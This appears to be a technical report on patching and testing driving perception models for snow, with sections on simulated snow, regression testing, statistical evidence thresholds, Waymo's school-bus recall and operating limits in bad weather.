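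Models do not always drift as they adapt. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three adaptation methods through 256 batches of small, artificially corrupted photographs and found no collapse in accuracy. When a corruption returned after 160 batches of others, accuracy on it was the same as before or slightly higher. But the test was short compared with driving. A car that updated its model on every frame, at ten frames a second, would make 36,000 updates in an hour.

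Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, combine entropy with a check on whether the car is now where the model had planned for it to be. Their method also keeps a running average of recent weights, limits how far an update can move the weights from that average, and undoes any update that doesn't bring the earlier plan closer to the car's actual position. In a test with noisy images, the collision rate without the undo step was slightly higher than with no adaptation.

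In severe simulated snow, the method recovered an average of 26% of the path-planning accuracy that six driving models had lost, and reversed 20% of the increase in collisions. For UniAD, one of the six, the predicted collision rate was 0.29% in clear images, 0.97% in snow and 0.84% in snow after adaptation. The updates take only about 20 milliseconds per frame.

The motion check may also work less well in a car that drives itself. These tests used recordings, in which the model had no control over the car, so a bad plan soon differed from the car's actual motion. A self-driving car follows the model's plan, so its motion will tend to match the plan even when the plan is bad. Fang and colleagues do report a simulated drive in which adaptation avoided a collision. In their main test they reset the weights after every scene, so that test doesn't show how adaptation would perform over a whole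 winter journey. A cautious developer could reset the weights to the originals before each trip.

### From a failure to the next release

Companies with fleets can repair their models repeatedly. Engineers find a failure, such as missed buses on snowy roads, and search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, for example by rare-example mining. People or larger models label those scenes. The engineers then retrain the model on the old and new data together, test it and send it to the cars, and they repeat the process when the cars fail again. Including the old data helps prevent regressions like the one with pedestrians.

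Waymo describes parts of this process. It says it trains its AI on the snowy miles it has driven, tests the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and then expands its service with rules about the conditions in which cars may operate. The account gives no accuracy figures from before and after the snow training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. Tesla's retraining for low visibility in 2022 is another example, also without published results.

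The number of new examples that retraining needs is hard to predict. The definition Schmidt and colleagues use to stop counting snow as a corner case sets no number, and the 20 memorised images show that a few examples may help very little.

Snow also slows the process. If engineers discover a failure in late February, they may have only a few weeks to record similar scenes, and they may have to wait until December to test the retrained model properly on real roads. For a failure at traffic lights in Phoenix, they could complete the same steps within weeks.

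### Whether larger models make patches unnecessary

A model trained on enough varied data might not need separate repairs for buses in snow, half-covered signs and fog. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* provides some of the best evidence for this view. SAM3 had no training on the test drives, yet it averaged 53.8 over the four snowy routes, compared with 34.8 for the original YOLOv8. On the campus route, YOLOv8 fell from 41.7 in good light to 30.9 in snow, while SAM3 rose from 49.6 to 55.6. With 30 images in each setting, SAM3's rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large drop. Yang and colleagues likewise found that classifiers pretrained on larger and more varied image collections had consistently higher worst-group accuracy.

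The researchers who tested SAM3 consider a score of 56 too low for safe driving. That score is less bad than it sounds, because the measure also penalises loosely fitting boxes and SAM3 scores about the same on everyday photographs. Its score of 26.8 on unlit highways is a clearer weakness. SAM3 is also too slow to run in a car, although the retrained YOLOv8 shows that a small detector can be trained to do much of what SAM3 does.

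Breadth of training probably matters more here than the type of network. SAM3 is a transformer, and its testers attribute part of its success to a transformer's ability to use context from the whole image. But DETR, also a transformer, was the least robust of the five clear-weather detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested in other conditions.

End-to-end driving models have not solved the problem so far. All six that Fang and colleagues tested planned less accurately in simulated snow. But they are a weak test of what scale can do, because the largest has only 132 million parameters and they learned to drive from nuScenes, which contains no snow. Schmidt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that coping with the open world remained a major challenge despite foundation models and end-to-end driving, but they didn't measure how quickly the gap was closing.

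The two positions overlap. Waymo says it is building one system for all conditions, but it still made special trips to record snow for it. The poor results of the weather-specific models and the success of patching nine tasks together also favour a single model over separate repairs. But the single model still needs examples of the rare cases, and someone has to identify which ones are missing.

Larger models are also easier to patch. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* found that larger versions of CLIP lost less accuracy on old tasks for each gain on a new one, apparently because fine-tuning changed their weights less. A developer with a large model may therefore need fewer patches and lose less accuracy with each one.

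## Can simulated snow replace real snow?

The MIT edit needed only one snowy picture, an artificial image of a police van, but retraining a detector can take thousands of labelled examples, and real snowy recordings are scarce. Developers can make artificial examples by altering clear-weather photographs, calculating how snowflakes disturb a sensor, or generating whole scenes with a world model. All three methods have improved results in real bad weather in public tests. But where researchers also trained on real snow, the real snow helped more than the simulated snow.

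### Altering a clear photograph

The simplest method, an overlay, changes the pixels of an existing image. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, by researchers at Bosch, gives a recipe for snow:

1. Overexpose the bright areas to imitate settled snow.
2. Scatter white flakes over the picture.
3. Remove 70% of the colour and shift the rest towards blue.
4. Darken the result.

Nothing in the scene moves, so the labels remain valid. But the first step depends on brightness alone, so a pale wall can turn to snow while dark asphalt stays bare. The method also changes only the photograph, so if the car has a lidar, its scan still shows clear weather.

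Style transfer learns from examples how to make a clear picture look snowy. A common version, CycleGAN, trains one network to turn clear pictures into snowy ones and another to turn them back, and penalises both when the result differs from the original. It doesn't need photographs of the same street in both conditions. The penalty makes the networks less likely to alter objects in the picture, but they still can.

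*Vision in adverse weather* (2022) tested this method on detectors for racing cars. Adding only artificial water droplets to sunny training images made the detectors 1.2 percentage points worse on real droplets. Training on all the conditions together made them 4.4 points better, so variety may have mattered more than how realistic the droplets were.

Newer image generators can repaint part of a picture to match a written description. *Diffusion-Based Image Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation in Outdoor Robotics* (2025) uses existing labels to select the ground and has a generator cover it in snow. The generator sometimes added people, bushes or animals, and even human limbs when it had too little guidance. These additions have no labels, so a second model has to search the images for them.

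*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared overlays with generators on 40 clear photographs from ACDC. Three vision-language models judged whether each altered picture showed convincing snow and preserved the original scene. They accepted 3% of the snowy pictures made with Albumentations, a standard overlay library, and 82 to 93% of those from four generators. Real snowy photographs scored 92%. The generators may have matched that score partly by exaggerating the snow, since light snow is easy to overlook.

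The two approaches failed for different reasons. Across all the weather conditions, the judges rejected pictures from a second overlay library almost entirely because they looked artificial. With two of the better generators, they rejected pictures mostly because the scene itself had changed, which can make the labels wrong.

### Realistic pictures and useful pictures

A convincing picture isn't necessarily better for training. The Bosch team trained a network to assign a class to every pixel, first using clear images alone, then adding overlays, then adding pictures from a longer pipeline that combines a driving simulator, a diffusion model and a style-transfer network. They tested it on real ACDC images. The longer pipeline supplied about five synthetic images for each real bad-weather image in the comparison set. Scores are the average overlap between predicted and labelled areas, in percent.

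| Training data | Real snow | Real clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Clear images and overlays | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Clear images, overlays and longer pipeline | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Clear images and real bad weather | 82.5 | 78.8 |

In snow, the overlays closed 15% of the gap between training on clear images and training with real bad weather, and the longer pipeline closed 16%. The overlays did almost as well even though they used Albumentations, the same library whose snow the judges almost always rejected. The pipeline's largest gain was in clear weather, which suggests that it helped by adding variety rather than accurate snow. Some of the real images' advantage must also come from the new streets and objects in them.

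Bad synthetic pictures can make a detector worse. In a separate test, adding pictures from one diffusion model to the simulator's own lowered average precision over all weather from 29.9 to 20.6. To limit such damage, the team blended each diffusion picture with the simulator image it came from, and gave the simulator image more weight for objects that the diffusion model draws badly, including 90% for cars and buses. But the simulator has no snow, so a bus in a blended snow scene has the right shape and almost no snow on it.

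### Calculating what a snowflake does to a laser pulse

Lidar is easier to simulate from physical principles because each point comes from a single pulse. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, convert a clear scan into a snowy one as follows:

1. For each of the lidar's layers, scatter snowflakes at random around the car. The snowfall rate determines their number and sizes.
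2. For each pulse, find the flakes in its path and the share of the beam that each one blocks.
3. Calculate the echo from every flake and from the object behind them.
4. Keep only the strongest echo. If it comes from a flake, the point moves to the flake. If it comes from the object, the point stays but gets weaker.

Leaving out some details of the instrument, the strength of an echo is proportional to

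ρ · s / R²

where ρ is how well the surface reflects, s the share of the beam that hits it and R its distance. Take a flake 5 m away that blocks 2% of the beam, and a car 50 m away that receives the other 98%. If both reflect equally well, the flake gives 0.02/25 = 0.0008 and the car 0.98/2,500 = 0.0004. The flake's echo is twice as strong, so the scan gains a false point at 5 m and loses one on the car.

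The simulation can also add a film of water up to 1.2 mm deep to the road. Water reflects much of the light away from the lidar, so parts of the road disappear from the scan. The boxes around the cars remain correct, although a box may contain very few points. The matching camera image still shows clear weather, so the method is unsuitable on its own for a detector that combines the two sensors.

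Hahner and colleagues trained seven detectors on 3,469 clear frames and applied the snow simulation to every tenth frame, or about 350. All seven detectors improved on 1,404 real frames of heavy snow, by 0.5 to 2.1 points of average precision for cars. PV-RCNN gained the most, from 39.7 to 41.8, and its clear-weather score also rose slightly, from 45.4 to 45.7.

The details of the simulated physics seem to matter. An earlier simulator, LISA, weakens every point according to its distance, whereas the new one weakens only points behind a snowflake. Training with LISA lowered PV-RCNN's score in heavy snow to 39.2. Filtering the snow out of the scans lowered it further, to 38.6, because the filter also deleted valid points.

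None of these detectors trained on real snow, so the experiment can't show how much better real snow would have worked than simulated snow. Anand and colleagues compared the two, simulating snow with a physical model that calculated the flakes and lost points and a neural network that predicted the brightness of each remaining point. Training on real snowy scans alone gave the best results. When only half of the training scans were real snow, filling the other half with simulated snow worked better than filling it with clear scans. Simulation is therefore useful to a developer who has some real snowy scans but not enough.

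### Generating the whole scene

A world model can change the weather, the light and the surroundings together. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, describe how NVIDIA makes training videos with one:

1. Software draws the lanes, signs and vehicle boxes from a real recording as a bare outline video.
2. A language model rewrites the recording's caption for new conditions, such as snow.
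3. The world model generates a realistic front-camera video that follows the outlines and the caption. Another model extends it to the car's other cameras.
4. A vision-language model looks for faults such as vanishing objects. It rejected 3% of the clips.

The boxes exist before the video, so they can serve as its labels. But if the generator leaves out a vehicle, the label for that vehicle remains. *FrozenDrive* (2026) reports that a competing generator often removed parts of the scene or gave an object different shapes in different camera views.

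Another problem is that the outlines include lane markings and distant cars that heavy snow would hide. A generator that follows the outlines closely may draw lane markings on a road that should be white. If it hides the markings and cars realistically, the detector will be expected to find labeled features that no longer appear in the picture.

Ren and colleagues trained one camera detector on real clips alone and another on equal numbers of real and synthetic clips in each round of training. The synthetic clips included snowy, rainy and foggy versions of the real ones. The researchers tested both detectors on real recordings, with separate scores for rain, fog and night, but not for snow. The table shows average precision for vehicles, using a version of the score that tolerates some error in distance.

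| Real clips | Test | Real clips only | With synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | All | 29.9 | 33.7 |
| 2,000 | Rain | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| 2,000 | Fog | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| 20,000 | All | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| 20,000 | Rain | 43.2 | 46.8 |
| 20,000 | Fog | 41.8 | 44.2 |

Synthetic clips helped in every row, but ten times as many real clips helped much more. In fog, the real clips added 15.3 points and the synthetic ones added 4.3. The gains in rain and fog were close to the gain over all conditions, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to weather. Some of it may have come from the extra training, since the second detector was trained on twice as many clips in each round.

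A lane-detection test provides a better comparison because it also included equal numbers of clips altered with Albumentations. With 2,000 real clips, the score in fog was 52.4 without synthetic data, 55.1 with the Albumentations overlays and 57.2 with the world model. The simpler overlays therefore produced more than half of the world model's gain.

NVIDIA's system can also generate lidar scans from the same outlines or from camera images, which helps keep object positions consistent between the two sensors. Adding synthetic scans to 1,000 real clips raised the average precision of lidar detection from 15.5 to 18.1 for buses and from 19.5 to 20.3 for trucks, but lowered it from 37.1 to 36.6 for cars.

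Waymo (2026) has announced its own world model, which produces camera and lidar data together. It is based on Google DeepMind's general world model, Genie 3. Waymo's demonstrations include the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow and a snow-covered street lined with palm trees. The company says its engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, and that the model can turn dashcam video, such as footage from Norway, into what a Waymo car's sensors would record.

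These are company statements supported by demonstrations, and the announcement contains no measurements of how closely the simulated snow matches real snow or how much it improves detection. Google DeepMind has since introduced *Genie 4*, which it calls its most realistic world model yet, but more realistic video would not by itself make simulated lidar more accurate.

### Adding a rare vehicle

Generators can also add rare objects to ordinary scenes. In *MultiEditor*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) added vans, of which the KITTI training set contains only 1,297. They used 3D models of ten vans from another dataset, which software can render from any angle. One network blended each van into the photograph while another produced its lidar points, and the two exchanged information so that the results would match. The system scored 3.2 on a measure of mismatch between image and lidar, compared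 with 11.3 when separate tools edited each sensor's data.

The team added 1,192 generated samples to the training set, almost doubling the number of vans. YOLOv5's average precision for vans in photographs rose from 27.0 to 31.5, and from 21.2 to 23.0 when the boxes had to fit more tightly. PointPillars, a lidar detector, improved from 43.0 to 48.4 on easy vans, but only by 1.2 points on moderately difficult ones and 0.6 on hard ones.

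Ten source vans can provide many new positions but few new shapes, which may be one reason the gains were uneven. Lu and colleagues report results only for vans, so any losses on other classes are unknown. They also did not test the detectors in bad weather. To apply the method to a bus in a snowstorm, a developer would have to add snow to the bus itself as well as insert the bus into a snowy scene.

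### The circularity objection

Developers generate snowy scenes because they have recorded too few. If they train the generator on those same recordings, it has few examples of how snow affects a sensor. Its output may look plausible but lack ice on the lens or clutter in the scan, and a detector trained on that output won't learn to handle either. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that driving generators often reproduce extreme weather poorly because it is rare in their training data. Filters like the ZYT team's make this worse by discarding some of the few snowy clips.

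Physical simulation partly avoids the problem, because the equations for a laser pulse don't come from driving data, but someone still has to decide which effects to include. Most simulators leave out the snow that settles on cars, even though it seems to have helped detectors in the real scans from *Beyond the Snowflakes*. Researchers can correct a simulator with real data, but that again requires real snow. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, trains a network on snowy CADC scans to adjust the brightness of simulated points.

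Another answer is that a world model can learn about snow from other people's videos. Waymo argues that most driving simulators learn only from roads their developers have recorded, whereas Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied video collection. NVIDIA's model similarly trained on tens of millions of general clips, then on 20,000 hours of driving selected to balance weather and other conditions. This is a good answer for cameras because ordinary video includes many snowy streets, but it is weaker for lidar because ordinary video contains no laser echoes. Simulating snow's effect on a lidar scan still requires physical equations or scans recorded in snow.

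The best reply would be to check the simulation against real storms. Waymo says it uses weather data from its fleet to evaluate and improve its simulations, but its account includes no results. A developer who lacks recordings of the same moment in both conditions can still compare averages, such as the number of false points per scan or points on a car at a given distance. Training on simulated snow and testing on real snow, as Hahner and colleagues did, checks more directly whether the simulation is useful.

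How realistic simulated snow has to be depends on the error it is meant to fix. If a classifier mistakes a bus for a snowplow because the road is white, it mainly needs examples of other vehicles on white roads, and a crude snow texture can be enough, as with the police van. If a lidar detector misses a pedestrian among thousands of false points caused by snow, the simulated points have to appear roughly where real snow would produce them. Training on misplaced points could make the detector worse.

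## How can a developer tell that a patch works and has broken nothing?

Editing, retraining and simulated snow all leave the developer with two versions of the model, the old one and the patched one. The basic test is to run both on the same images, none of which played any part in making the patch, and compare their answers image by image. For a patch meant to fix buses on snowy roads, this takes three sets of test images:

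- Target cases, such as new photographs of buses on snowy roads. The measure is accuracy after the patch minus accuracy before it.
- Variants that the patch should also help with, such as fire trucks in snow, buses in snow at dusk, or snowy roads in another city. The measure is the same subtraction.
- Everything else, where the measure is the regression rate, the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong.

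For the target cases, it is safer to hold back whole drives, or even whole storms, than individual frames. Successive frames of the same bus are nearly identical, so if some of them went into training, the rest mostly test what the model has memorized. A developer who tries 20 patches and keeps the one with the best score has also partly fitted the patch to the test, so the final check needs images that nobody has used before.

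The third set should contain plenty of snowplows, ski slopes and pedestrians in snow, because a snow patch is most likely to cause new errors on them. A random sample of driving footage would include very few of them. For a detector, the set also needs snowy streets without buses, since a patched detector may start to detect buses that aren't there.

### Ten fixed, eight broken

Suppose a developer runs both versions on 1,000 images and gets this result:

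| | Right after the patch | Wrong after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the patch | 942 | 8 |
| Wrong before the patch | 10 | 40 |

The patch raises accuracy from 95.0% to 95.2% by fixing the model's answers on ten images and breaking them on eight others. A patch that fixed two images and broke none would give the same figures. If the ten fixed images show distant parked cars and the eight broken ones show pedestrians, the patched model is more accurate but probably more dangerous.

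Those 18 images are also the only evidence about which version is better, because both versions score the same on the other 982. A fair coin tossed 18 times has a 41% chance of landing heads at least ten times, so this result is almost no evidence that the patch improved the model.

Researchers call the eight broken cases negative flips. Retraining can cause them even without new data, because a network that starts from different random weights makes somewhat different mistakes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues reduced them in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021) by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right. The weighting matters because an exact copy of the old model would avoid negative flips but keep all of the old model's errors.

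They also found that combining the predictions of several networks produced fewer flips, but running several networks takes more computing power than a car can easily spare. *ELODI* (2022) trains a single network to reproduce most of that benefit. These methods reduce regressions but don't guarantee that none remain. Both papers studied image classification, not driving detectors.

A developer can run the old and patched versions on a huge amount of unlabelled footage and have people label only the frames on which the two outputs differ. This takes little labelling to find the predictions that flipped, but it misses every mistake that the two versions share.

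### How many snowy encounters are enough

When the MIT researchers checked their snow edit, correct answers fell from 227 to 224 out of 246. Like any net figure, this doesn't show how many images the edit broke and how many it fixed. It may have broken three and fixed none, or broken ten and fixed seven. Even if it broke exactly three, the 95% interval for the share of such images it would break runs from roughly 0.3% to 3.5%. Few developers would worry about the low end, but at the high end one snowy image in 28 would get worse.

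Finding no errors at all doesn't prove that a model is safe, either. If a detector misses a vehicle with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the detector therefore has to get through about 3,000 snowy encounters without a miss. With one encounter per mile and snow in 1% of miles, that takes 300,000 miles of ordinary driving. Each miss along the way raises the requirement:

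| Misses | Snowy encounters needed | Miles if 1% are snowy | Miles if 0.1% are snowy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7,800 | 780,000 | 7.8 million |

The last column is closer to Waymo's position in October 2025, when snow made up at most about 0.1% of its miles. A large fleet can still cover such distances. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), put the company's total at nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. But the table's distances cover encounters with vehicles of every kind. If one encounter in 100 involves a bus, showing the same result for buses takes 100 times the distance, or 30 million miles even if 1% of those miles are in snow.

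A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss. A developer who wants a reasonable chance of passing has to plan for several times as many encounters.

The encounters must also be independent. A camera that saves ten frames a second records 3,000 frames in five minutes, but if they all show the same bus through the same iced lens, they amount to little more than one observation. Strictly speaking, the result applies only to the software version tested. A company that changes its software every few weeks would never collect enough encounters on the road if it had to restart the count with each release.

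### Replay, simulation and closed courses

In replay testing, engineers run the new software on stored sensor recordings and compare its output with the labels or with the old version's output. Once a fleet has recorded 3,000 snowy encounters, developers can test every later release on all of them without collecting new ones. However, if developers keep tuning the software to the same recordings, it will gradually overfit to them.

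Replaying recorded drives works well for testing a detector, because its output doesn't affect what the camera recorded. It works less well for testing planning. If the new software would have braked two seconds earlier, the recording still shows the car driving on and other drivers reacting to that.

In a simulator, the scene changes with the car's decisions, so engineers can test braking and steering as well. They can also run the same encounter with the bus at 40 m, 60 m and 80 m. The results become less reliable the more the simulated snow differs from real snow.

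On a closed course, the sensors, brakes and weather are real. Engineers can park a bus on a snowy track, hang a dummy pedestrian in front of it and repeat the test until they understand the result. But each run takes minutes, and engineers have to wait for snow. A hundred faultless runs only show that the failure rate in that particular set-up is below about 3%. Closed courses are better for checking that a car can do something at all than for measuring how rarely it fails.

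Waymo combines these methods with driving on public roads. According to Peña, no single metric is enough to judge the system's safety, and the company uses 12 methods, each with its own acceptance criteria. The leads of the 12 methods report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a safety board of top executives. Peña told the senators that no software update goes out without this review. The German testing company TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. The audit confirmed that the programme follows industry standards, but this doesn't show that a particular update works.

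### Why a better classifier may not make a safer car

Other software uses the classifier's output and can cancel out an improvement or turn it into a new problem. Tracking software already compensates for isolated misses, so a patch that halved their number would hardly change how the car drives, even though it would greatly improve the detector's score. A patch would do more for safety if it shortened long runs of misses or let the car track the vehicle ahead steadily from farther away.

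A patch can disrupt sensor fusion because engineers tuned the fusion software to the old model's confidence scores. If the patched model gives everything in snow a higher score, the software may rely on the camera too much when ice covers half the lens. Similarly, if the planner brakes whenever the detector reports a bus with more than 50% confidence, a patch that raises confidence in snow will prevent some collisions and cause some needless braking on a slippery road.

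Testing the detector or the planner alone will not reveal these effects, so developers have to test the whole car again after changing any part of it. A Waymo software update in August 2025 is a good example, although it involved neither snow nor a classifier patch.

### Waymo's update and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped for such buses but then drove past them too early.

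Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with NHTSA, traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and it had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

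This regression arose from the combination of an old rule and a new prediction method. Testing each separately might not have revealed a problem. If Waymo already had the review process that Peña later described, the August release passed that review.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and went on before the stop arm had retracted. This was the first event the company later traced to this fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records a media report of a Waymo passing a school bus in Atlanta on the same day. That car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

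Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying an increase in how often its cars passed stopped school buses. The word "increase" suggests that some had done so before the August release, so the new fault may not have been the only cause. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo rolled it out in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what the company calls successful validation. The fix stopped the software from treating clearing the way as more important than staying stationary for a school bus. It also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses.

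Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after all 3,067 affected cars had the new software. By then it knew of no collisions related to the fault and 12 traffic citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November.

### What happened after the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place, and that the district counted five more violations by 20 November. Some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would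 comply and whether it planned a recall. Her email listed 19 violations in Austin, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January.

In December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

A test of that length could not have shown that the problem was solved. Even if each car had met a bus once a minute without a mistake, there would have been only 480 encounters, enough to show that the failure rate was below about 0.6% but no more. According to CBS News, Peña told the Senate hearing that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters every single week". At 2,000 encounters a week, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean about 12 violations a week. The session may have been more useful for collecting data,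 because Peña also said Waymo was working with the district to record different lighting patterns.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives its preliminary findings on one of the later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, in clear, dry daylight, an empty Waymo coming towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

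The November fix could not have prevented this, because the car left after a person gave it the wrong answer. The detector might well have passed a replay test of the encounter. To catch this kind of failure, Waymo would have to test the remote assistants as part of the system, including what they see on their screens and how quickly they have to answer.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and the Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of that, but there are far fewer Waymos than other cars, so a fair comparison would need both groups' violations per encounter. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Peña as saying that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That record is relevant to the company's overall safety but doesn't measure this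 fault, which had caused no crashes.

### Recognition or behaviour

In most of the cases that regulators and Waymo have described, a car that drove past a school bus had probably recognised it but responded wrongly. The cars covered by the recall had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so they had evidently detected it, but they then moved when they should have waited. More training images of school buses would not have corrected that error.

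Recognition problems may still have contributed. On 12 January, the car stopped but needed help determining whether the bus's signals were active, and Waymo's interest in lighting patterns suggests that its software has had trouble recognizing them. The Austin transport director also told Ekbatani that some cars did not stop before passing. Those cases could involve a missed bus, a misread signal or a planning error.

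NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires evidence that would separate these causes, including video of each incident and a reconstruction of the path the car planned and the movements it predicted for others. The detector failed if the reconstruction shows no bus, and prediction failed if it shows a bus that the software expected to drive off. The agency also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, what role the remote assistants play, and what the company has changed in the relevant software since March 2020.

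The investigations are still open. The NTSB has added another incident, from 25 March 2026, to its case, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman concludes that the recall did not fully solve the problem and expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports the agency's finding that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. That is a serious result for a fix meant to stop the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for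 only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 12 in the next 19, most would have happened after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by over 40%.

NHTSA marked both Waymo's own incident count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The post also quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March".

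The rule for zero events gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence in that reply is. If the period from the end of March to early November contained 20 school weeks with 2,000 encounters each, Waymo's cars went through 40,000 encounters without a citation. The citation rate would then be below 3 in 40,000, or about 1 in 13,000. But a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, especially where the buses have no cameras, and Peña did not say how many of the weekly encounters involve a bus stopped with its signals on. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number and a full count of violations, the agency could calculate the failure rate before and after the fix.

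## When should the car decline to drive?

A company that can't show that its patch works in heavy snow can narrow its cars' operational design domain (ODD) to exclude heavy snow and have each car stop safely when conditions reach that limit. This requires no new training images or changes to the detector's weights, and it can take effect within hours. But the car still has to recognise when the snow is too heavy, and a car that stops in a storm can block the road or get hit from behind.

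### How a car stops at the edge of its limits

A driverless service can apply its weather limits in six steps:

1. Before the trip, staff check forecasts and official warnings and decide whether to send cars out at all.
2. During the trip, the car estimates the weather and the state of the road from its own sensors, weather stations and reports from other cars in the fleet.
3. Software compares these estimates with the limits, such as a maximum snowfall rate.
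4. Near a limit, the car slows down, changes its route or alerts a remote operator.
5. Past the limit, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop that brings it to a minimal risk condition. In that condition the car is stationary and stable, in a place where a crash is less likely.
6. It stays there until conditions improve or someone collects it.

Waymo has compared such a stop to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass, according to the technology news site TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

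A service with a human driver on board has the easier option of handing over control. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026) describes May Mobility's vans in Eden Prairie, Minnesota, which drive themselves about 60% of the time. Human drivers took over completely in a snowstorm on 9 December 2025, and they also drive whenever the temperature is below 0°F (−18°C), because the sensors aren't rated for such cold. The temperature limit is easy to apply with a thermometer, but no single instrument can measure whether a detector will miss a bus.

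The limit doesn't have to be a simple yes or no. A car can keep driving in worsening snow if it slows down enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect a stationary vehicle. The earlier formula for stopping distance, with the same braking delay and friction values, gives the highest safe speed:

| Detection distance | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, packed snow |
|---|---|---|
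| 85 m | 111 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 40 m | 73 km/h | 42 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 19 km/h |

A speed of 29 km/h may be reasonable on a city street in a snowstorm. On a freeway, driving that slowly could cause a collision, so the company would have to keep the car off the freeway well before detection distance fell to 20 m.

To use such a table, the car needs its detection distance and the friction of the road. It can estimate the first by checking whether it still detects buildings and signs that its map shows ahead. This estimate is rough, because a building is much easier to detect than a dark car. Friction is harder to estimate before the tyres start to slip.

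### Why the perception problem remains

Recognising heavy snow should be easier than recognising a bus in it. Snow affects the whole scene, usually for minutes at a time, and Pitropov and colleagues graded snowfall by counting snow points, which doesn't require identifying any object. Forecasts and weather stations also help. Still, NHTSA found that Tesla's degradation detection, which has a similar task, often warned too late or not at all.

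False alarms are also a problem, because weather beyond the limit is rare. Suppose snow exceeds the limit in 1% of driving minutes, and the software detects 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 10,000 minutes, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and miss 5 minutes of dangerous snow. More than half of the alarms would be false, even though the software classified about 99% of the minutes correctly. If the car waited until an alarm had lasted a minute, it would avoid many needless stops, but when the alarm was correct, a car moving at 72 km/h would travel another 1.2 km in snow that was too heavy.

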